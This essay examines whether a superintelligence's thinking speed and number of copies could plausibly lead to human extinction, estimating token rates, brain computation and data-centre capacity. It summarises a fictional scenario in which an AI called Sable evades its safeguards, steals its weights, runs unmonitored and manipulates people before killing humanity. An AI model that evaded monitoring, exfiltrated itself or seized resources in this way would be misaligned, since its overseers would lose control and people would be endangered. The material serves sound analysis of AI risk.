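# Whether a superintelligence's speed and scale would make human extinction plausible

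## The argument and the premises it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science, engineering and strategy. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed what would happen if somebody built one, and some of them expect that everyone would die. One version of their argument, based on speed and scale, is that the machine would think so fast, run in so many copies and build so much industry that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people, whether or not the machine set out to kill anyone.

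The fullest popular statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and names three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether a superintelligence with bad goals would defeat humanity, and what would happen before a superintelligence existed. The argument from speed and scale bears on the second question and assumes a capable system with bad goals.

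A system with "bad goals", called *misaligned* here, pursues aims that its developers did not intend and that give human survival little or no weight. Engineers also use the word for much milder faults, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain effectively all power over events on Earth. *Extinction* means the death of every human.

Takeover can happen without extinction. Chimpanzees don't control what happens to their forests, but they still exist. A catastrophe could also kill most people but not all, an outcome that writers on AI often group with extinction. Nielsen (2025) does so openly in *ASI existential risk*. He notes that some catastrophes might kill "only" hundreds of millions or billions, but uses one shorthand for the whole range because war, failed infrastructure or ecological collapse could kill the survivors. That suits his purpose,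 which is to ask how worried people should be. An argument that humans would go extinct needs a further premise about what would kill the survivors, and there could be many of them. Of the 8.3 billion people now alive, a plague that killed 99 percent would leave 83 million, and one that killed 99.99 percent would leave 830,000.

### Six premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A misaligned superintelligence exists.
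2. It thinks much faster than people.
3. It runs in very many copies.
4. Its speed and numbers let it acquire physical production that needs no people: mines, power plants, factories and robots that can build more of themselves.
5. This production grows until it meets planetary limits.
6. Nothing in the system's aims or surroundings makes it spare people.

Therefore everyone dies.

Premise 1 is an assumption. Premise 2 is mostly about physics. A transistor switches billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times, and Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to derive an illustrative 10,000-fold advantage. Premises 3 and 4 are about engineering. Premise 3 covers chips and electricity, and premise 4 covers nearly everything else in an economy. Premise 5 combines physics, engineering and motives. Sunlight, land and the heat that the Earth can radiate to space limit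 how far industry can grow, engineering determines how fast it approaches that limit, and the system must also have some reason to keep building. Premise 6 is about the system's motives, and about whether people, states or other AI systems could still give it a reason for restraint.

Premises 2 and 3 can partly substitute for each other, and a system that reasoned much better than people might need neither. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies with no difference in brain size or architecture. Smallpox and local allies accounted for a good part of that dominance, so the example supports their point less than they suppose.

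Premise 4 is much harder to do without. While people run the power stations and the chip plants, a system that killed everyone would soon stop running itself. Only a system whose aims did not depend on its own survival could ignore that. Premise 5, by contrast, matters only where the killing is a side effect. If industry stopped growing well short of planetary limits, people could go on living beside it, unless the system killed them on purpose. So the structure is closer to this than to a plain list:

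```
(1) and ((2) or (3) or much better reasoning) and (4)
    and ((5) or deliberate killing) and (6)
```

Deliberate killing, however, requires a stronger version of premise 6. Death as a side effect requires only that the system have no reason to hold back, but to hunt down survivors it would need a reason to do so, such as that they might interfere or build a rival.

Even premise 1 has a substitute. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, no matter who wields it. He imagines a doomsday cult member asking an obedient superintelligence for a virus. His model is the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to use sarin gas and biological weapons. In this scenario a human motive replaces premise 6, and the system need not be misaligned. Refuting the six premises would therefore not rule out this separate route to catastrophe.

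### Where the premises come from

The early texts are mostly about thinking and contain little about factories. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing was describing a takeover, but the mathematician Irving John Good raised the possibility of extinction in a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good wrote that a machine good enough at designing machines would set off an "explosion", and that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

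Six years later, Good (1965) published the paper that most later writers cite, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Premise 1 in effect describes the case where this condition is not met.

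Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He jokingly valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted that the value might be negative. He also saw that satisfying premises 2 and 3 would draw on the same resources. He thought computers would probably reach a pulse rate a million times that of the brain, but that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well, because the human cortex has some five billion neurons (his figure) working at once. He allowed that it might not need to be, since reliable components might need far fewer operations than neurons do. Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

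Good treated intelligence as one quantity, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for a reading group, describes them. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. The forms differ in what they do well at first, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually build the others.

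Speed and numbers help in different ways. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Speed (premise 2) therefore helps more than numbers (premise 3) when each step depends on the one before. But copies have an advantage over human groups, which have to recruit and train their members. Each copy of an artificial mind could start with everything its predecessors had learned, as Bostrom pointed out in a 2009 piece for the online magazine Edge. Copies might also share a goal, which members of human organisations seldom do.

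A million copies might not do anything close to a million times the work. In the discussion under the reading-group summary, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. He blamed the way science is organised. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Early work on it won a Nobel Prize with a fairly simple experiment, and each later experiment in the field was harder. The first participant had not published his data, so we have only his word for the size of the fall. The disagreement still matters for premise 4, because better organisation could fix the problem he described, but running out of easy discoveries would slow an artificial workforce too.

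### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on an invented scenario that covers every step of the argument. A company trains a system, Sable, on 200,000 chips running in parallel. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, and it thinks in its own language, which the engineers cannot read. It evades its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, Sable then recruits human helpers through cults and organised crime, and sets up a robotics and biological laboratory in a remote barn with money from a man it has manipulated through gambling wins.

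A plague follows and lasts for years, but it does not kill everyone. Sable then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Fusion generators double in number every hour, and the oceans boil. The remaining people die. Biology thus causes the second outcome, the death of most people, and industry causes the third.

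Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Spectator that this was "crap". He says he has built more robots than anyone else on the planet and that "we can do pathetically little with them". He argues that putting robots to work takes far longer than people imagine, which would leave time to stop a malevolent machine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who shares much of the authors' wish for regulation, told the magazine that he puts the probability of AI killing everyone at 2 percent or higher, which is far from the claim in the book's title.

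Brooks's objection and most of Kraus's are to premise 4. Kraus writes that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could stop Sable at each barrier it slips past. Companies could guard their weights better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap language models could read a system's memory and emails for signs of malice. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, some of them on the human side. In the story, the rest of the world also doesn't adapt. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers every time.

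These objections seriously weaken the story as a forecast, but they weaken the argument less, because Sable is not yet a true superintelligence when it steals its weights and starts the plague, and premise 1 begins with one. But premise 4 does not follow from premise 1 alone. A superintelligence that starts out in a data centre still depends on people for electricity, chips and physical labour, and the authors concede that it would probably need human cooperation at first. Whether premise 4 holds depends a good deal on how long that dependence lasts and how visible the system is in the meantime.

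### Why indifference might be enough

The argument concerns the means machines would use to reach their goals, and nobody in this literature expects them to hate people. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, including acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also does better to acquire resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. More energy and matter would help with almost any open-ended goal, and people need some of the same energy and matter to stay alive. Researchers at the Singularity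 Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, located the danger in that overlap.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not care about people. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving any of those final goals.

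Gallow criticises the second thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random. He found some biases, towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but did not find that such an agent is more likely than not to acquire resources. One reply is that his simplest model gives the agent a single choice, whereas agents gather resources to be better placed for later choices. That seems right, but it does not establish what share of possible goals would lead an agent to gather resources. For premise 5, the goal of the system in question matters more than that share. An open-ended aim, such as proving as many theorems as possible, gives a system a reason to keep building, while an aim that a few machines can satisfy may not. Premise 6 needs separate support because a system could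 have a reason to want resources without having a reason to take the last of them from people.

### Orders of magnitude and doubling

Most of the remaining premises depend on very large numbers, and two ideas make these easier to understand. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a thousand is three orders of magnitude more than one. *Exponential growth* means that a quantity keeps doubling in a fixed length of time, called its *doubling time*.

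If an automated factory takes a year to build another like itself, and every new factory does the same, one factory becomes two after one year, 1,024 after ten, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. Every ten doublings multiply the number by about a thousand. An observer would see little for most of that time, because after twenty years there are only about a tenth of one percent as many factories as there will be after thirty.

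Suppose the planet has room for a billion factories. Starting from one factory and doubling every year, growth would reach that limit in about thirty years. If the true limit is ten times higher, reaching it takes only 3.3 years longer. But if each factory needs ten years to copy itself, the thirty years become three hundred. The argument is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the estimate of the planet's limits than to errors in the doubling time.

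## How much faster a digital mind could think

Premise 2 is about *serial speed*, which is how fast one mind completes a chain of steps when each step needs the result of the last. A mathematical proof is such a chain, and so is a plan in which every move depends on the one before. A mind can finish the chain sooner only by taking less time per step or by needing fewer steps.

### Transistors and neurons

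Transistors, which are electronic switches, outpace even fast neurons by a factor of at least ten million, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat that whole ratio as a speed-up. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that the work of one neural firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. Starting from a billion operations a second, the calculation behind their 10,000-fold figure is:

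```
1,000,000,000 operations a second / 1,000 per firing = 1,000,000 firings a second
1,000,000 / 100 firings a second in a fast neuron    = 10,000
```

A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one would complete a year of thought in about 53 minutes, and a forty-year career in a day and a half. At a million times human speed, the year would take about 32 seconds. Human delays would be longer for such a mind by the same factor. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-second pause before someone answered would be equivalent to almost three hours.

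Signals also travel faster in machines. The quickest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes 1.5 milliseconds. Signals in wires and optical fibres move at more than half the speed of light, over a million times faster, and cover more than 200 kilometres in that time. A machine could therefore be far bigger than a brain and signals would still cross it sooner.

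However, the machine's maximum size shrinks as the speed-up grows. To think 10,000 times faster and keep the brain's balance between computing and communicating, a machine must be small enough for a signal to cross it in 150 billionths of a second. At half the speed of light, a signal travels about 22 metres in that time, the size of a large room in a data centre. For a machine that thinks a million times faster, the limit is 22 centimetres, hardly larger than a human brain.

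### What the thousand operations count

Most of the uncertainty in the 10,000-fold figure comes from the 1,000, and readers of the book argued online about what that number represents. Critics took it as the total amount of work. A neuron receives signals through about 1,000 connections, each connection needs at least one arithmetic operation, and the circuit for one operation contains thousands of transistors. On that reading, 1,000 is much too small, perhaps by a factor of millions.

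Defenders of the passage replied that it counts steps that happen one after another. A thousand circuits can handle a thousand connections at once, which takes a lot of silicon but hardly any time. Adding up the results takes about ten rounds if the circuits add them in pairs. A chip needs roughly eight clock ticks for a multiplication, so it can do more than a hundred in a row in a thousand ticks. One critic who had called the passage false then withdrew the charge.

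Yudkowsky and Soares's own explanation supports the defenders. They picture hundreds of transistors that together represent one neuron's state and change 1,000 times in sequence for every firing. They are not predicting what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters, and the 1,000 covers only passing on a signal, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on the size of that computation, but they would be surprised if its longest chain of steps needed well over a thousand switchings, because biology tends to work in parallel.

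That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and it assumes a machine with as much of its circuitry as possible built for this one job. Yudkowsky and Soares write that digital minds could be this fast on hardware that already existed in 2025. The transistors existed then, but nobody had wired them together in this way.

### Clock ticks and thoughts

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that a chip's clock rate is not the rate at which it finishes anything useful. His example was the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. A language model on a GPU produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the GPU has to take the text so far through a series of *layers*. A large model has about a hundred layers,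 and each requires at least two multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after the other.

Nvidia's A100, a GPU widely used at the time, has a clock that ticks 1.4 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With other delays added, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. The model must do 200 of these in a row to produce each token, which takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks. It can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second.

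Erdil called it "sloppy" to infer thinking speed from clock rate. He accepted that AI systems could think faster than people, but denied that the models of the time did so in any meaningful sense. He preferred to compare the total arithmetic that brains and machines do each second, which is more relevant to how many copies could run than to how fast each one thinks.

In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader objected that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what an average developer writes, if quality is set aside. Erdil replied that quality can't be set aside, because a model with fewer layers is faster but also worse. If speed alone made a language model a faster thinker than a person, a pocket calculator would be a faster thinker than the language model. He also gave the example of chess programs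 in 1997, which on ordinary computers could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more time per move.

Another reader argued from power density that a chip able to run the brain's computation at all should be able to run it much faster than the brain does. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for a brain, and engineers usually use a higher power density to raise the clock rate. The comparison is good evidence that the brain operates far below what physics allows, but it doesn't establish how many sequential steps a thought requires.

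Erdil was right that the clock rates of 2024 machines were no guide to how fast they thought, and the book's argument holds only as a claim about what someone could build. But much of Erdil's 20 milliseconds came from economic choices rather than physical limits. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take under a millisecond. Operators accepted the longer time because it let one chip serve many users cheaply.

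### How fast models write in 2026

Some operators now pay for speed. Edwards's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 68 tokens a second at standard speed in February and about 2.5 times as many in a premium fast mode. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed. The mode runs on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. Both numbers are the seller's, but VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports a similar result from an outside firm. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI services, measured the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times the speed of the next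 cloud service, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median.

A small model can run much faster. The chip maker Taalas has built Llama 3.1 8B directly into a chip's circuits and claims more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, confirms that the chip is real but adds that storing the model's numbers at very low precision clearly hurts the quality of its answers.

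The table below uses rough everyday human rates of 60 words a minute for fast typing, 150 for speech and 240 for silent reading.

| | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 1 |
| Person reading | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 |
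| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 |

Words are an awkward unit for comparing typing with activities such as playing the piano, so Zheng and Meister used bits in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), their survey of many kinds of human behaviour found that the information affecting the outcome of a task flows at about 10 bits a second in all of them. For typing, this includes the choice of key but not the force of the keystroke. A very fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and ordinary English carries about one bit per letter because the next letter is often predictable, so the total is about 10 bits a second. At the same rate per letter, 750 tokens a second of about four letters each is about 3,000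 bits a second, or 300 times the human rate.

People probably can't close this gap by connecting their brains to computers. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with very many channels might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. But their estimate of human processing speed measures behaviour rather than thought, so a chess player who thinks for half an hour before moving a bishop counts as having produced about five bits.

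### Why a fast writer can be slow at a hard task

The same distinction matters for language models, which generate text to reason as well as to answer. On a hard problem, a model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, and each new token depends on those before it. The time it takes is the number of tokens divided by the number generated per second, plus any time spent waiting for other programs.

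Suppose a mathematician solves a problem in an hour by reasoning silently at the pace of speech, which comes to 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. A model that needed the same 12,000 tokens and generated 750 a second would finish in 16 seconds, 225 times faster. If the model needed a million tokens, it would take 22 minutes, which is less than three times faster than the mathematician. An ordinary service generates 68 tokens a second, about twenty times the pace of speech. At that speed, a million tokens would take four hours, and the model would be slower than the mathematician.

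The numbers in this example are invented, and no accepted rate exists for converting human thought into tokens, partly because much human thought isn't verbal. The speed-up depends heavily on that rate. It could also change with better training, since a more capable system might need far fewer steps than today's models, and perhaps fewer than a person.

In measurements so far, whole tasks have sped up less than token generation. Cerebras (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generated tokens up to 14 times faster on its chips than on the standard service, but completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster and questions from a difficult academic exam 6.9 times faster. Some of the time was presumably spent running other programs, which the chips did not accelerate. If token generation was 14 times faster throughout, these programs took about 12 percent of the original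 time on the professional tasks, and even instantaneous token generation would have made those tasks only about nine times faster. The share may be smaller, because 14 is the maximum speedup. A superintelligence could also rewrite some of the slow programs, so the ceiling of nine applies only to present-day software.

### What limits serial speed

To generate a token, a conventional GPU must read the model's weights from separate memory chips. The speed of this transfer is the *memory bandwidth*. Operators can spread the weights over many GPUs, each of which reads only its share, but the GPUs must then exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how these two delays trade off. In a simplified form, with everything in microseconds, his model is:

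```
time per token = L x 4 x 2 x (sqrt(N) - 1)  +  R / N

L = number of layers
4 = exchanges of results per layer
N = number of GPUs
R = time one GPU would need to read all the weights
```

Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and an Nvidia H100 GPU would take about 42,000 microseconds to read them all. A single GPU with enough memory would therefore produce 24 tokens a second. The rate peaks at about 234 with 26 GPUs. With 100 GPUs, reading the weights takes almost no time, but the exchanges between GPUs take so long that the rate falls to about 160. Adding GPUs beyond the optimum therefore slows a single chain of thought, even though the extra hardware can serve more users.

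The model has two consequences for premise 2. Doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20 percent, because exchanges between chips still take as long as before. The time per token also grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, a rule that fits published speeds well, so an AI model a hundred times larger would run about ten times slower on the same kind of hardware. If a superintelligence has to be much larger than current models, its speed advantage will be smaller.

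GPUs have improved slowly by this measure. Erdil estimates that each new Nvidia generation raised the speed at a given cost by about 25 percent. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. His more detailed model gives maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second for five large language models on H100s. Those figures already include *speculative decoding*, which can roughly double the speed by having a small model draft several tokens one at a time and the large model check them all at once.

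Cerebras gets past the GPU limits by putting memory right beside the processing circuits on each wafer. A wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory, with over 6,000 times the bandwidth of one H100. The company assigns whole layers of GPT-5.6 Sol to different wafers, so only intermediate results have to travel between them. The 14-fold gain in speed is much smaller than the increase in bandwidth, presumably because the standard service already spreads the model over many GPUs.

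Hard problems require more tokens, and each token may also take longer to produce as the text grows, because the model has to read stored information about all the text so far. In Erdil's example, a model with 123 billion weights has to read 36 gigabytes of this information for each new token once the text reaches 100,000 tokens. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, but one reading of them can serve many users at once, while the information about each user's text has to be read separately. With more than about seven users at that length, the stored information exceeds the weights in the amount of data to be read.

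### How large a speed-up the evidence supports

On ordinary services, AI systems in use in 2026 have been measured writing about 20 times as fast as people speak. On the fastest specialised hardware for large models, the figure is 200 to 300 times. These are writing speeds, and the advantage on hard tasks could be much smaller. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a target of up to 5,000 tokens a second for the largest models in 2027, about 1,500 times the rate of speech. This is a company's sales goal, but the Taalas chip makes it less far-fetched. The chip runs a 32-layer model at 17,000 tokens a second, which works out to under two microseconds per layer. At that pace, a 100-layer model would produce about 5,400 tokens a second, before any delay between chips.

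Other time savings could come from the model itself. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to reduce delay, including terser reasoning, programming languages designed for machines, and training a model to do intermediate steps internally without writing them out. It suggests that all ten together could cut one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. This 150-fold gain is only an informed guess, because several of the savings overlap and nobody has combined them. The essay also argues that a small lead can decide a direct contest. For example, a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors because it detects the human hand beginning to move.

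Physics allows much higher speeds. One commenter on Erdil's post sketched a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a model. For 175 billion connections, it would need as much silicon as several hundred thousand H100s. He treated a human reaction as a chain of about 187 layers and allowed ten clock ticks for each. Running a million times faster than a person would then require 6 to 10 billion ticks a second. The fastest production processor listed in a comment under *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a chip from 2012, reaches 5.5 billion, and clock rates have risen only slowly since the mid-2000s. For a 10,000-fold speed-up, the same design would need at most 100 million ticks a second, which home computers exceeded in the 1990s.

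Someone pointed out in reply that a single chip with a million billion such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that the clock could tick only 300,000 times a second, about 300 times the rate the commenter had assumed for the brain. The commenter then proposed dividing the circuits among thousands of smaller chips with optical links. That removes the need for a single clock, but a signal passing through every layer still has to cover the distance, so the machine's speed would depend on how tightly its builders could pack it.

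At 10,000 times human speed, the known limits on clock rates and signals allow a brain-like machine the size of a large room. It could work only if a neuron's contribution to thought needs no more than about a thousand steps in series. A million-fold speed-up looks much harder for anything organised like a brain. The machine would have to fit into a space about 22 centimetres across and get rid of 20 megawatts of heat, even if it used as little energy per thought as the brain does. Its power density would be about three times that of a desktop processor, throughout a volume of six litres. A mind that needed far fewer steps than a brain does could escape this limit, but nobody knows whether such a mind is possible.

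If a system could solve problems in as many tokens as a person uses, existing hardware would let it think about 200 times faster, and a year of human thought would take it a little under two days. That would be enough for Premise 2, without either of the larger figures.

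## How many copies could run, and on how much energy

The chips that run one mind at 200 times human speed could instead run many slower copies, which are the subject of Premise 3. Copying a trained model's weights takes minutes, whereas raising and educating a person takes about twenty years. How many copies can run at once depends on chips and electricity, and money buys more of both. Delays between chips limit serial speed however much hardware is added, so the number of copies may matter more than how fast each one thinks.

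Copies can also learn from each other in a way that people can't, because when one copy learns something through a change to its weights, an operator can apply the same change to all the others. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives this as the main reason to expect copies of one model to collaborate better than people do. In the discussion there, a defender of the claim conceded that it holds only within one family of models, because an update to a system that works on proteins may be useless to one that writes Python. Identical copies would also have the same blind spots.

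### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of how many human-level minds a computer could run usually start from the brain. Chips are rated in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

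He gave most weight to counting the signals that pass between neurons. Neurons can fire a hundred times a second, but he thinks they average only between one firing a second and one every ten seconds. The sum is then:

```
10^14 to 10^15 synapses x 0.1 to 1 firings a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second
x 1 to 100 FLOP per signal                          = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s
```

A synapse is a connection between two neurons. One FLOP per signal is enough for the simplest models of what a signal does to the receiving neuron, and the factor of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation each neuron needs to "decide" whether to fire and gets the same range, and he thinks learning probably fits within it too. The brain also uses slower chemical signals and other kinds of cell, but most experts who had a view on these did not expect them to do most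 of its processing.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does a billion calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The retina does much more than that, and neural networks that predict the firing of its cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the whole brain, Moravec's estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s and the networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith did a similar calculation with image-recognition software and the visual cortex, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he describes some of the inputs as "very made-up".

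Researchers can also estimate the brain's computing power from how much information it moves around, which may be easier to measure than computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that 18 to 640 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Supercomputers do about 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step of communication, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single graphics chip and arrived at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either figure. His remaining method, which uses a physical limit on the energy cost of computing, is discussed with that limit below.

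Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These estimates are rough, because he is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have no consensus, and he warns that the people willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

These estimates are also of how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than is necessary. The summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the same job. That number of bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. A *brain-equivalent* is the computing power assumed to match one brain, usually 10^15 FLOP/s, and is subject to all of this uncertainty.

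### What one data centre could run

The largest AI data centres now draw about as much electricity as a city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026, updated November 2026) lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, and Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, second, with about 946.

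Colossus 2 makes the better example because an estimate of its computing power exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would have the peak performance of 1.4 million Nvidia H100s in 2026. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the total is 1.4 × 10^21. If a brain runs on 20 watts, the same 946 megawatts would feed 47 million brains. The number of artificial ones depends on which of Carlsmith's figures is right:

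| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain-equivalents at Colossus 2 | Watts for each | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 140 million | 6.8 | one third |
| 10^14 | 14 million | 68 | 3.4 times |
| 10^15 | 1.4 million | 680 | 34 times |
| 10^16 | 140,000 | 6,800 | 340 times |
| 10^17 | 14,000 | 68,000 | 3,400 times |
| 10^21 | about 1 | 680 million | 34 million times |

On the central estimate, today's chips use about 34 times as much energy per operation as the brain. The H100's specifications give nearly the same ratio, since it draws 700 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s and the brain draws 20. Chips and brains would be equally efficient if matching a brain took about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so at the bottom of Carlsmith's range the chips are already more efficient.

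All these copies run at human speed. Running each one 200 times faster would cut their number from 1.4 million to at most 7,000. The actual number would be lower, because running copies that fast leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. However, a copy can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a full-time job.

Running a copy takes memory as well as arithmetic. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics chips and deep learning, points out in *Brain Efficiency* that one GPU of 2021 could do a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory. About a thousand GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it at once, because all the copies would use the same weights. He put the power at about a kilowatt per copy, not far from the 680 watts in the table. A thousand different minds would need far more memory,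 because each would have its own weights. The hardware is therefore better suited to running many copies of one mind, which is the case assumed in the argument from scale.

Another way to estimate the number of copies is to use language models instead of the brain. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the best models of its time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP per token. At the higher figure, Colossus 2 could in principle generate 1.4 billion tokens a second, matching the output of 420 million people all talking at once. Real services generate far fewer tokens than their chips could in theory, and a model can need many more tokens than a person to solve a hard problem. Still, both this estimate and the brain-based one are in the millions unless the conversion is off by a factor of hundreds.

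### How fast the capacity is growing

Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was equivalent to 80,000 H100s that August and 300,000 the following June. If the trend continued, the largest site would grow from 1.4 million brain-equivalents to 14 million in just under two years.

Electricity use at the top sites has risen almost as steeply as computing power. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest size in September 2024, draw 70 megawatts. Colossus 2 has fourteen times the computing power and draws over thirteen times as much electricity. This comparison slightly overstates the rise in electricity use, because the 70 megawatts excludes the rest of the servers, but most of the growth in computing power has clearly come from adding hardware.

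That can't go on indefinitely without better chips or much more power. Matching all eight billion human brains at 680 watts each would take 5.4 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity supply of about 3.5 terawatts. At the brain's own 20 watts each, it would take 0.16 terawatts, less than a twentieth of that supply. The number of minds that could run without building new power stations on a huge scale therefore depends heavily on how far chips can improve.

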